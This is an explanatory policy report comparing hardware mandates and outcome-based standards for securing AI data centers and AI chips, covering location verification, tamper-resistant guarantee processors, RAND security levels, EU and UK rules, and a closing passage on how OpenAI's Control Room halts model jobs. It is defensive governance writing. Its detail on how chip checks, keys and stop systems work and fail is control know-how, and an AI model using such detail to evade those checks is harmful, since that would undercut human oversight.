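# Requiring Specific Safety Hardware or Setting Performance Standards for AI Data Centers

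## Two ways to write a safety rule for an AI data center

An AI data center houses the computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. Governments have begun to regulate these facilities and the chips inside them, partly because the same machines can serve a foreign military or hold a model worth stealing. A safety rule can either require particular equipment, such as a chip that reports its own location, or require a result, such as that no chip leaves the building, and let the company choose how to achieve it. Regulators of cars, pipelines and offshore oil platforms faced this choice long before there were AI chips. In the United States it has come up again in the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on March 26, 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

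### Chips, operators and customers

The main component of an AI data center is the AI accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's widely used H100. A server typically holds several accelerators, often eight, and a fast internal network connects the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model at once. Each chip depends on firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. Firmware matters for regulation because a manufacturer can update it on chips it has already sold, whereas changing the circuits requires new chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), therefore proposed firmware updates as an early measure for chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling.

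The operator runs the machines. Some operators are AI developers that use their own chips. Others rent chips out, either alongside other business, as the large cloud companies do, or as their main business, as neoclouds do. Their customers work over the internet and may be in another country. Operators already know a fair amount about these customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the data that cloud providers collect for purposes such as billing and fraud detection, including chip-hours, the type of accelerator, power draw and network use. But each provider has data only on the use of its own machines, so it has an incomplete record of a customer who splits work among several providers and no record of work that a company does on machines it owns.

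The main parties a rule could bind are the chip maker, the exporter, the operator and the cloud customer. "Chip maker" here mostly means the company that designs the chip, such as Nvidia or AMD, since a different company usually fabricates it. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Chip Security Act that the Michigan congressman offered in June 2026, exempts companies that only fabricate chips.

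US law reaches exporters most readily, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It can also cover operators abroad. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that, under a BIS rule of November 19, 2026, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers controlled chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies when the use changes after delivery, even if the company now holding the chips took no part in the original sale. Some customers have duties of their own. The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations (ten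 trillion trillion), and these developers may well rent their chips.

These parties can do different things. A chip designer can put a function into firmware, which the operator cannot rewrite on a well-designed chip. The operator, not the designer, has guards and cameras at the site. Chips also change hands, and a duty to track them can lapse at each sale. For that reason, *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many owners it has had. That entity could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

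### Four aims

The rules under discussion serve four aims: stopping diversion, protecting model weights, making large training runs visible, and being able to halt a computation.

Diversion is the movement of a legally exported chip to a place or user that the export terms forbid. CSET calls it "indisputable" that this happens, with China among the destinations, though the exact volume is unknown. The proposed remedy is location verification, which is any method of confirming that a chip is where its license allows. An inspector can count serial numbers, or a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) can time a chip's replies to estimate the chip's maximum possible distance.

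Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it, so they are the main thing a thief would want from a data center. BIS controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, and removed that control in the November 2026 rule. A data center can protect weights with ordinary security, such as locks, staff vetting and limits on outgoing network traffic. It can also use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner cannot read or alter.

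Governments also want to know when someone conducts a very large training run, because they treat computing power as a rough proxy for what a model can do. Visiting the building is not enough to check, because an AI data center contains no physical traces that separate a permitted computation from a prohibited one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. As Ansari points out, the EU's threshold relies on figures that developers report themselves. So did a US reporting duty that one executive order created in 2023 and another revoked in January 2025. Two technical functions could supply better evidence. Compute metering counts the operations a chip performs so that someone can report or cap them. In remote attestation, a device provides a signed statement that lets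 a distant party check the device's identity and the software it runs.

Some proposed hardware would stop a computation as well as monitor it. CNAS described an "operating license" for chips, in which a security module checks for a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and blocks the chip when the key expires. The license was aimed at owners who had acquired chips in violation of an export agreement and users who refused a legally required verification process. Ansari also describes caps that stop a chip automatically at a preset number of operations. Functions that report on or limit a chip's use are called hardware-enabled mechanisms, and they may be in the chip, its firmware or attached hardware.

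A measure that serves one of these aims may do nothing for the others. A chip at its approved address could still be training an unreported model, and a thief could still be copying the model's weights over the network.

### How regulators classify rules

The terms for comparing rules come from older hazardous industries. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine how to design rules against rare but catastrophic accidents. *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the resulting 2018 report, sets out a framework based on two distinctions.

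One distinction is between rules about means, which require an action such as installing a particular type of valve, and rules about ends, which require an outcome such as keeping sulfur dioxide emissions below a limit. The other is between micro-level rules, which address a single link in the chain of causes leading to a harm, and macro-level rules, which address the final harm. US car regulation uses both levels. To reduce deaths and injuries on the road, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has issued hundreds of standards for separate contributors such as lighting, braking and stability. To reduce fuel use, the agency sets an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and lets the manufacturer choose weight and engine size.

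Together the two distinctions give four types of rule:

| Type of rule | Name in the National Academies framework | Example from other industries | Example for an AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment mandate | Micro-means | Install a particular type of valve | Install firmware that replies to a landmark server |
| Performance standard | Micro-ends | Keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a limit | Keep every exported chip at its approved site |
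| Management-based rule | Macro-means | Establish and carry out a safety management program | Analyse how thieves could take chips or weights, then write a plan and follow it |
| General duty or liability | Macro-ends | Keep the workplace free from recognized hazards | Pay damages if stolen weights cause harm |

An equipment mandate specifies the device, feature or procedure that a regulated party must use. A performance standard specifies a result and lets the party choose how to achieve it. A management-based rule requires a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examined this approach in their 2003 article *Management-Based Regulation*. It suits problems for which no single solution fits every firm and results are hard to measure. In food safety, for example, processors study the hazards in their own production and plan controls for them.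 Liability, unlike the other approaches, imposes a penalty only after harm occurs, and the National Academies caution that it may be unacceptable as the only control where the harm could be catastrophic.

People in the field use "performance-based" both for rules that set a measurable limit and for rules that require a management system. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), an essay in The Regulatory Review by Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, calls the second use a mistake. Coglianese sat on the National Academies committee, and Menzies was its staff director. A firm can satisfy a management-based rule without showing that its risk has gone down. So when a data center company offers to accept "performance-based" security rules, it may be agreeing to meet a measurable limit or only to have a management system.

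In export law, "performance" can also mean the computing speed of a chip. BIS refers to the "performance parameters" of controlled products in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In January 2026, BIS (2026) opened some sales to China to case-by-case review, on certain conditions, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The November 2026 rule on data centers applies once the customers it targets have access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, or about 570 chips at the 21,000 ceiling. These numbers determine which chips or data centers a rule covers, but they are not performance standards, because nobody is required to achieve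 them.

### One requirement written three ways

Suppose a US company exports 1,000 accelerators to an operator abroad, and the government wants them to stay at the approved site.

As an equipment mandate, the rule might require every exported accelerator to run firmware that answers a landmark server once a day. The chip designer must write the firmware, the exporter must confirm before shipment that each chip has it, and the operator must keep it running and connected. An inspector can check much of this by examining a chip, even before it leaves the country.

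The performance standard would be shorter. It would require that no accelerator leave the approved site without permission from BIS. The rule would naturally bind the operator, because it controls the building. The operator could use locks, seals, cameras, stock counts, timed signals or anything else that works. The government would have less to write, but it would be harder to check compliance because somebody must establish where 1,000 chips are.

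Under a management-based rule, the operator would have to analyse how chips could leave the site, adopt a written plan to prevent it, train its staff, audit the plan every year and correct any problems the audit finds. The regulator reads the plan and checks whether the operator follows it, which requires officials who can tell a serious plan from a token one.

The same events can be a breach of one version and no breach of another:

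| What happens | Equipment mandate | Performance standard | Management-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip lacks the required firmware, but all 1,000 are on site | Breach | No breach | No breach, unless the plan called for the firmware |
| Smugglers take three chips, all with the firmware installed and running | No breach at the time of the theft | Breach | No breach, if the plan was sound and the operator followed it |
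| The operator never wrote a plan, but all 1,000 chips are on site | No breach | No breach | Breach |

The firmware could still help in the smuggling case, since late or missing replies would alert the government. An equipment mandate of this kind produces evidence, but the government needs another rule, such as the terms of the export license, to punish the loss.

An operator could also meet the location standard perfectly and the harm could still occur, because the harm depends on what people do with the chips. A company in an embargoed country can rent chips that never move. BIS (2026) gave this as its reason for the November 2026 rule, which it designed to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries.

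Rules often combine the types. For sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, BIS sets a management-based condition by requiring the Chinese buyer to have adopted export compliance procedures, including customer screening. It also requires an independent third party in the United States to test the chip's performance and security before the sale.

### Between a named device and a bare result

Equipment mandates and performance standards are the two ends of a range. A strict mandate can specify a part down to its version. A looser one can require a technique, such as timed signals to a landmark server, and accept it from any supplier. An even looser rule can require only a function, such as verifying location. Huizenga's text takes this last approach, requiring an exported chip to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted it. Mechanisms that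 could qualify include on-site inventories, periodic attestations by a trusted company and signals to a landmark server, so the Commerce Secretary could in principle accept a manual on-site inventory instead of new firmware. The text is still not a pure performance standard, because an exporter with no mechanism in place would be in breach even if all its chips stayed where they belonged.

A rule can become more or less prescriptive over time. CSET advises regulators to start by letting each responsible entity choose its own form of location verification, then, after a testing period, either mandate whatever has worked best or keep the flexible approach. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide for policymakers by Avellar and co-authors, lists methods that a government could put in place in about a year. The flexible stage would need this sort of list.

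A rule can also name a device and leave its function open. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a guarantee processor, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and can check and enforce agreed rules on the chip's use. Those rules could concern the chip's location or the total computation behind a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats location checks as a secondary use of such hardware. CNAS similarly said that governments that mandate security features in chips need not use them immediately. Such a mandate could specify the equipment years before anyone had agreed on what it should achieve.

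## The case for requiring specific hardware

Advocates of equipment mandates argue that AI chips are much easier to regulate during manufacturing than after they are sold. A few firms design and manufacture the leading chips, which then go to data centers in many countries. A security feature that the maker builds in stays with the chip. Several proposals rest on this idea but differ in how much hardware they would require and how soon.

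### The main proposals

In January 2024, just over a year after the United States imposed broad controls on AI chip exports to China, CNAS proposed that every high-performance data center AI chip contain a hardened security module. The module would enforce operating licenses and block any chip whose firmware or software was not valid and up to date. CNAS argued that export controls were a poor tool on their own. It said they had to cover many products and countries to be effective, which hurt US firms and encouraged buyers to look for suppliers elsewhere, and that smugglers were evading them anyway.

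Much of this technology was already in use. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But manufacturers do not usually design commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. According to CNAS, tamper-evident chips might be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, while full tamper-proofing would make visits less necessary.

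The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) programme is more ambitious. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple developed it, partly in reports for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Their main goal is to make agreements between states possible, with export enforcement as an early application. Their guarantee processor would always be able to prove how a chip is used, but would enforce rules only if the chip's owner or a group of governments decided it should.

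In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, a treaty to put such features into all leading chips. He modeled it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to countries that do not comply with international safeguards. The allied states that control the chip supply chain would first give each leading chip a unique ID and record its owners in a registry. They would then add random audits, and later require security features on the chips, possibly including location verification, limits on networking and remote enforcement. Finally, they would withhold leading chips from countries that did not meet the standards of a new international AI agency.

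O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Their report, which came out of a workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers, mostly lists the problems engineers would have to solve. They want governments to have tools they can "choose to use (or not use)" later.

These works have overlapping authors, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among separate research groups would. Aarne co-wrote the CNAS report and the flexHEG reports, and Petrie also co-wrote the workshop report.

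### Few suppliers

One argument for requiring specific hardware is that a handful of companies control the supply of leading chips, and they are in a handful of countries, which Belfield lists as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. So if these governments agree on a rule, it will reach data centers everywhere, including in countries that never agreed to it. Belfield considers this supply chain easier to monitor than the nuclear one. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the international nuclear control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The rule could also be narrow, since it would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips.

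A few companies design most of the world's AI chips, but a hardware requirement would not reach all of them. According to the research organization Epoch AI, chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. A rule set by allied governments would not bind Huawei or Cambricon, another designer that Epoch AI tracks, because both are Chinese. The rule would also have to cover chips that companies design for their own use, many of which would be missed if it applied only to sales. Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to its in-house chips.

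Concentration in the chip industry makes a mandate practical even if chip owners are hostile, but it is no reason to prefer a particular device. Governments could just as well require every leading chip to be able to prove its location. That might be easier than specifying one security module, because the main designers build their chips differently.

### Many chips

AI chips are hard to monitor after sale because there are so many of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Inspectors cannot regularly visit that many chips, and a visit shows only where a chip is on that day. A chip that reports on itself could provide evidence continuously and at little extra cost per check.

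But inspectors do not need to see every chip. Belfield himself expects random audits to be enough to catch evidence of diversion, because anyone training a leading model needs a great many chips. If 1 percent of the chips registered at a large site are missing, an inspector who asks to see the chips for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

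The argument from scale is therefore strongest for the many smaller owners, and for questions that inspectors cannot answer by visiting, such as how much computation went into a model. It supports requiring a function rather than specific hardware, since any cheap and reliable way of reporting would do. It also depends partly on owners being hostile, because honest owners could send in their own figures, and the government would need secure hardware only where it had reason to doubt them.

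### Features that are hard to add later

A third argument is that chips should have governance features before governments need to use them. Manufacturers are producing growing numbers of chips without these features, and as O'Gara and colleagues point out, such chips are harder to govern. A firmware update cannot add a tamper-resistant enclosure or other missing hardware. Location checks, for example, work only if each chip holds a private key that its owner cannot read. An owner who could read the key could copy it to another chip, leave that chip at the approved address, and move the original.

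But the same delay is a drawback of the most elaborate designs. O'Gara and colleagues consider mechanisms that require major chip changes less promising, because these could take years to reach production, and especially value mechanisms that can work on existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* similarly describes early systems that would rely on locks, tamper-evident seals, sensors and cameras, with a modified network card acting as the guarantee processor for a whole server.

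Old chips also become less of a problem with time. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI accelerator lasts about three years, so a rule that covered only new chips would cover most chips in use within several years. Excluding older chips would matter most if somebody stockpiled them. Seals and firmware may be good enough for cooperative owners, so the case for building a feature into the silicon depends heavily on the risk of hostile ones.

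### Evidence that rivals could accept

The flexHEG paper makes an argument that applies mainly between states. Suppose two rival powers agree not to train any model with more than a set amount of computation. Each wants proof that the other is complying, but neither wants the other's inspectors to see its code. A neutral inspector could examine everything and report only whether each side had complied. The paper argues that the major powers are unlikely to trust anyone with that role, and proposes that the chips fill it. The guarantee processors in a data center would combine their records and produce a signed statement that a given model stayed under the limit, without revealing the exact figure or how the model works.

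Both powers would first have to trust the processors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe three ways to achieve this:

- Experts from both sides could review an existing design and demand a reason for every choice in it.
- The two sides could design a new processor together.
- Each side could make its own processor to a shared specification. Every device would contain both, and would lock if their outputs differed.

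Aarne and Petrie doubt that ordinary commercial security chips would be good enough. The chips' makers plan for weaker attackers and rush to beat competitors to market, and most buyers cannot judge how secure a chip is.

Even if everyone trusts a chip's design, the factory may not have followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines possible attacks from design through production, finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection, and recommends several layers of defense. Under the flexHEG proposal, experts would take sample chips apart and compare them with the published design, and the factories would be under international oversight.

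Aarne and Petrie also used a simple game-theory model to examine whether rivals would keep to such an agreement. The agreement was stable as long as a state that broke it had no more than a 75 percent chance of winning the resulting race, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and the states did not value winning at much more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. In practice, stability would depend on whether governments believe these conditions hold, which the model does not test.

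This is the strongest argument for requiring a named device, because rivals can examine a design only if someone has specified it. It depends entirely on distrust between states. The flexHEG proposal accepts that if the main states trusted each other enough, inspections and other simpler methods might make its hardware unnecessary. The argument is much weaker for a US export rule, where one government decides what evidence it will accept.

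### New rules by software update

AI changes quickly, so a law that sets a fixed technical limit may soon be out of date. With programmable hardware, governments could change the rules without replacing the chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the processor accept new rules only if an agreed number of authorized parties had signed them. A chip that missed its regular update, due perhaps every three months, would stop working. Owners could always return to a permanent basic version of the rules, which might only limit how many chips can work together, so that governments could not use updates to impose ever stricter rules. The processor could also block a forbidden computation before it happened, which would matter if the harm were too great for any later penalty to repair.

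The hardware can enforce only rules about things it can detect. The flexHEG paper acknowledges that a chip used to search for flaws in a computer system does the same work whether its user plans to fix the flaws or exploit them. Compulsory updates also give power to whoever signs them. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, often cited as a model, works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down their reactors remotely.

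This argument favors a programmable processor that the owner cannot bypass. But requiring one is useful only against owners who would refuse an update, because others could install new reporting software on the machines they already have.

### Why advocates want to start early

The timing argument is that governments can impose a worldwide hardware rule only while a few friendly countries control production, and the hardware will take years to develop and spread. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop the most demanding features and another four years for them to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, the features would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. If production spreads to more countries before then, governments could have a finished design but no way to make every manufacturer use it.

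Advocates disagree about how soon that could happen. Belfield thought it unlikely for the foreseeable future, since the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Ansari thinks the window is already narrowing and cites evidence that some Chinese-made chips are approaching the performance of recent Western ones. O'Gara and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have started designing their own chips. US law can still reach these chips because the companies are all American, but the trend makes it harder to write one detailed specification that fits every product. Strict rules could even speed up the loss of control. Ansari describes a game-theory model by Yoon and co-authors in which overly strict export controls push the rival country to develop its own technology faster.

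In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments should act soon because they may one day need to halt dangerous AI development and will be unable to if too many chips are untracked. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running one takes only a few, so governments would have to act before a dangerous model existed. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so Barnett recommends acting before there are clear warning signs. This reasoning would justify early action at almost any date, so it is persuasive only if the measures are cheap, and Barnett expects them to cost relatively little.

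### What advocates want now

Even the strongest supporters want governments to require only a few mechanisms soon. In CNAS's follow-up report, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024), Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri separated the mechanisms that were ready from those that needed research. They warned that rushed mechanisms could force a choice between security and usability, and did not strongly favor any one technical design.

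| Proposal | Use or require soon | Develop or test first |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Early operating licenses, added by firmware to chips bound for places with a high risk of smuggling | Tamper-evident and then tamper-proof security modules |
| CNAS, December 2024 | Checks on which country a chip is in | Tamper-resistant operating licenses and limits on linking chips together |
| *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* | Location checks, encryption and tamper response as possible export conditions | The full guarantee processor and proof of how a model was trained |
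| Belfield | Unique chip IDs and a registry, followed by audits | Required on-chip features, in the third of four phases |
| O'Gara and colleagues | No specific mandate | Proof of training, cluster size and location, and operating licenses |
| Barnett | Location checks on the next generation of chips, without which the chips would not run | Monitoring that can tell training a model from running one |

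Location verification is the most common near-term request, and several devices could provide it. Barnett's version is the strictest, because a check that the owner can switch off gives no assurance that a chip is not in a forbidden place.

Several of these proposals also use incentives instead of a flat mandate. In January 2024 CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department promise chip companies access to export markets if they built in specified security features. In the December paper's example of this approach, the department would normally approve licenses for chips with secure location verification, and deny them for chips without it, for sales to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Companies could still sell the older design elsewhere.

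*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 plan that goes further, requiring continuous licensing of the chips behind a defined class of frontier models, with tamper-resistant modules to prevent evasion. The paper treats adoption, rather than technical feasibility, as the main obstacle to governance through hardware. Petrie and colleagues, who designed flexHEG, were less confident about the technology. In 2024 they believed that some version of their design would work, but did not yet know how secure they could make it without affecting the chip's price and performance too much.

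## The case for setting outcomes and leaving the means open

Many arguments for hardware mandates support requiring a function, such as proof of location, more than they support requiring a particular device. Supporters of performance standards go further and would require only the result. They argue that an operator knows its own buildings, staff and software, and can usually find a cheaper way to reach a given result than an official who has to write one rule for everybody.

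### The official preference in US rulemaking

US presidents have told agencies to prefer performance standards for more than thirty years. Executive Order 12866 (1993) includes a principle for writing federal rules that directs each agency, "to the extent feasible," to "specify performance objectives, rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance". That sentence is unchanged in the order's current text, *EO12866 amended by EO14215*. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) shows that White House reviewers were still working under the order in July 2026.

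The order binds executive agencies, but a company cannot sue an agency for ignoring it, and Congress can still require specific equipment. The order exempts most rules on military and foreign affairs functions, but it covers rules on exporting non-defense goods, which include commercial AI chips.

Circular A-4, the guide to regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also favors performance standards, in both its 2003 version and the version that replaced it in November 2023. In January 2025, an order from the White House (2025) told OMB to revoke the replacement and reinstate the 2003 text. OMB's *Circular A-119* (2020) summarizes a trade statute as saying that agencies that develop standards should base them on performance criteria instead of design criteria "when appropriate".

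This preference has less evidence behind it than its long history suggests. The 2023 draft of Circular A-4 advised that performance standards are "often superior to engineering or design standards". The Regulatory Review's *OMB Should Promote Evidence-Based Regulatory Design* (2023) called the statement "astonishing" and suggested that it might owe more to ideology than to data. An earlier essay in the same publication, *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, described the advantages as theoretical and said researchers knew too little about how well such standards work.

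### Cost, invention and obsolescence

In theory, a performance standard costs an operator no more than a hardware mandate, provided the mandated device meets the standard, because the operator can always buy that device. It can cost less when operators' circumstances differ. Suppose one operator keeps all its chips in a single building, where location firmware would cost $300,000 a year and seals and independent stock counts would cost $120,000. A second operator has chips at 40 small sites, where the firmware would also cost $300,000 but counts would cost $900,000. A firmware mandate would cost the two operators a total of $600,000 a year. A performance standard would cost them $420,000, because the first would choose counts and the second would choose firmware.

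That comparison leaves out the cost of proving that a method works. If each operator had to spend $100,000 on proof, the standard would cost $620,000 and the mandate would be cheaper. So a performance standard saves the most where operators differ a lot and a regulator can check the result cheaply.

Copying equipment rules from elsewhere is risky because AI data centers differ from ordinary ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring techniques that work in ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at the data rates of an AI data center. A rule that named a standard network monitoring product might therefore be impossible to follow there. Decisions about containing an attack are also harder, because downtime wastes expensive computing time.

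Engineers are also still trying out different designs. At a July 2026 workshop on AI data center security, Qualcomm presented a way to keep data confidential while memory chips process it, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise presented trusted execution environments that several parties can check, according to the agenda from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026). Regulators writing a hardware mandate that month would have had to choose between these designs or ignore both. Under a performance standard, a company that invents a better design can use and sell it without waiting for a rule change.

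Requiring a specific device also gives its maker market power. The maker can raise the price and has a reason to lobby against any amendment that would admit competitors. This is a particular danger with AI chips, because a specification based on one company's security module could shut out other companies. A mandate can reduce the problem by accepting any supplier's version of a technique.

Equipment rules also go out of date. If a rule requires an encryption method and somebody breaks that method, operators must keep using it until the agency amends the rule. A rule that requires only that nobody steal the weights never needs a technical amendment. Amending rules has become harder in the United States. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) describes an order requiring agencies to eliminate ten regulations for every new one. The order has exemptions, including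 for national security, so it may not slow a rule on chip exports, but it could slow one on domestic data centers.

### Security levels defined by the attacker

"Nobody may steal the weights" is a poor standard for other reasons. No facility can guarantee it, and a regulator would learn of a breach only after the theft. The research institute RAND offered a more practical kind of outcome in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a facility should be able to withstand:

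| Level | Attacker to withstand | Approximate resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state hacking organization on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
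| 5 | One of the most capable state organizations on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also listed security measures that it expected to be roughly enough for each level. But it defined each level by the attacker a facility must be able to stop, so a facility that could stop that attacker in another way would qualify.

This kind of standard becomes more demanding as attackers improve, whereas a list of required equipment would stay the same. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the report, expects AI models to make attackers with modest resources increasingly dangerous. If $1 million buys a more powerful attack in 2027 than it did in 2024, a facility must improve its defenses to stay at level 3, even though the standard's wording hasn't changed. The drawback is that an operator could fall below its level without having done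 anything, and might not know it.

Several groups are now turning the levels into usable standards. One is the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project with more than 50 participants from AI companies, data center operators, chip suppliers and the national security field, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) describes level 5 as a security posture that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations" by the most capable attackers. "Plausibly" is a reasonable word for engineers to use, because they cannot run a billion-dollar attack to test a defense. In a law it would cause disputes, because two competent experts could disagree about whether a defense could plausibly thwart such an attack.

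At the NIST workshop, Lisa Thiergart presented the level 5 work as an overlay, a set of additions and changes to an existing catalog of security controls. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends the same approach until there is a standard specifically for AI data centers. RAND presented a level 3 standard at the workshop, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation presented its own framework. Later that month, NIST released a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which examines threats to AI infrastructure and gaps in its protection. The public could comment until September 25.

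None of these documents is binding by itself. A statute, an export license or a government contract could make one binding, and its drafters would have to decide which part to require. Requiring the overlay itself would mostly mandate a long list of equipment and procedures. The drafters could instead require operators to withstand the level 5 attacker and accept the overlay as one way to do so, which would leave operators free to use other means.

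### Outcome-based duties in Europe and Britain

The European Union already has a performance standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Those that do not follow the Code must show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply.

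Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer first writes a security goal that identifies the attackers its defenses should stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, and insiders, so the minimum is close to RAND's level 3. The developer must also account for its model's current and likely future capabilities. An appendix lists measures, such as encrypting stored weights and keeping a record of every device that holds them. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

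This is less open than a bare standard and gives companies much more guidance. But the developer writes part of its own target, which makes the chapter partly a management-based rule. The chapter also binds the developer, not the building's owner, so a developer that rents its chips must contract with its cloud provider for the necessary protection.

Developers have to keep these legal duties separate from their voluntary commitments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, is voluntary, but the AI Act requires frontier developers to have such a policy (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI now has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under legal computing thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

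The UK's Cyber Assessment Framework is aimed at operators of essential services, which makes it a closer model for data centers. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, wrote it around four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting security events and limiting the harm from incidents. These are divided into 14 principles, and each principle into more specific outcomes. One outcome, for example, concerns control over who can reach the systems that support an essential service, but the framework does not specify which login device the operator must buy. An assessor judges whether the operator has achieved each outcome, using the framework's indicators of good and bad practice as a guide rather than a checklist.

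The framework is guidance and does not bind operators directly. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services to take appropriate and proportionate security measures, and regulators use the framework to decide whether operators have done so. The UK declared data centers critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but that status created no security duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring data centers into the 2018 regime if they have a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Nearly every site that trains large AI models is far above both thresholds.

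British assessors have to use a lot of judgment under this system. That suits a country with a few hundred regulated sites and an expert agency to advise on them. The system would be harder to apply to American chips in dozens of foreign countries, where assessors might have no right to enter the building.

### Turning a 35-second promise into a rule

An outcome can be more specific than "adequate" security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of November 18, 2026, describes how the company controls its most advanced models from training to public release, including with a central system for tracking and stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a job's model output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene".

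Control Room stops a job by withdrawing its permission to use the model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, explains that when monitoring software or a person triggers a stop, Control Room receives the job's identification number and marks the job as ended. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks its permission and refuses. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns.

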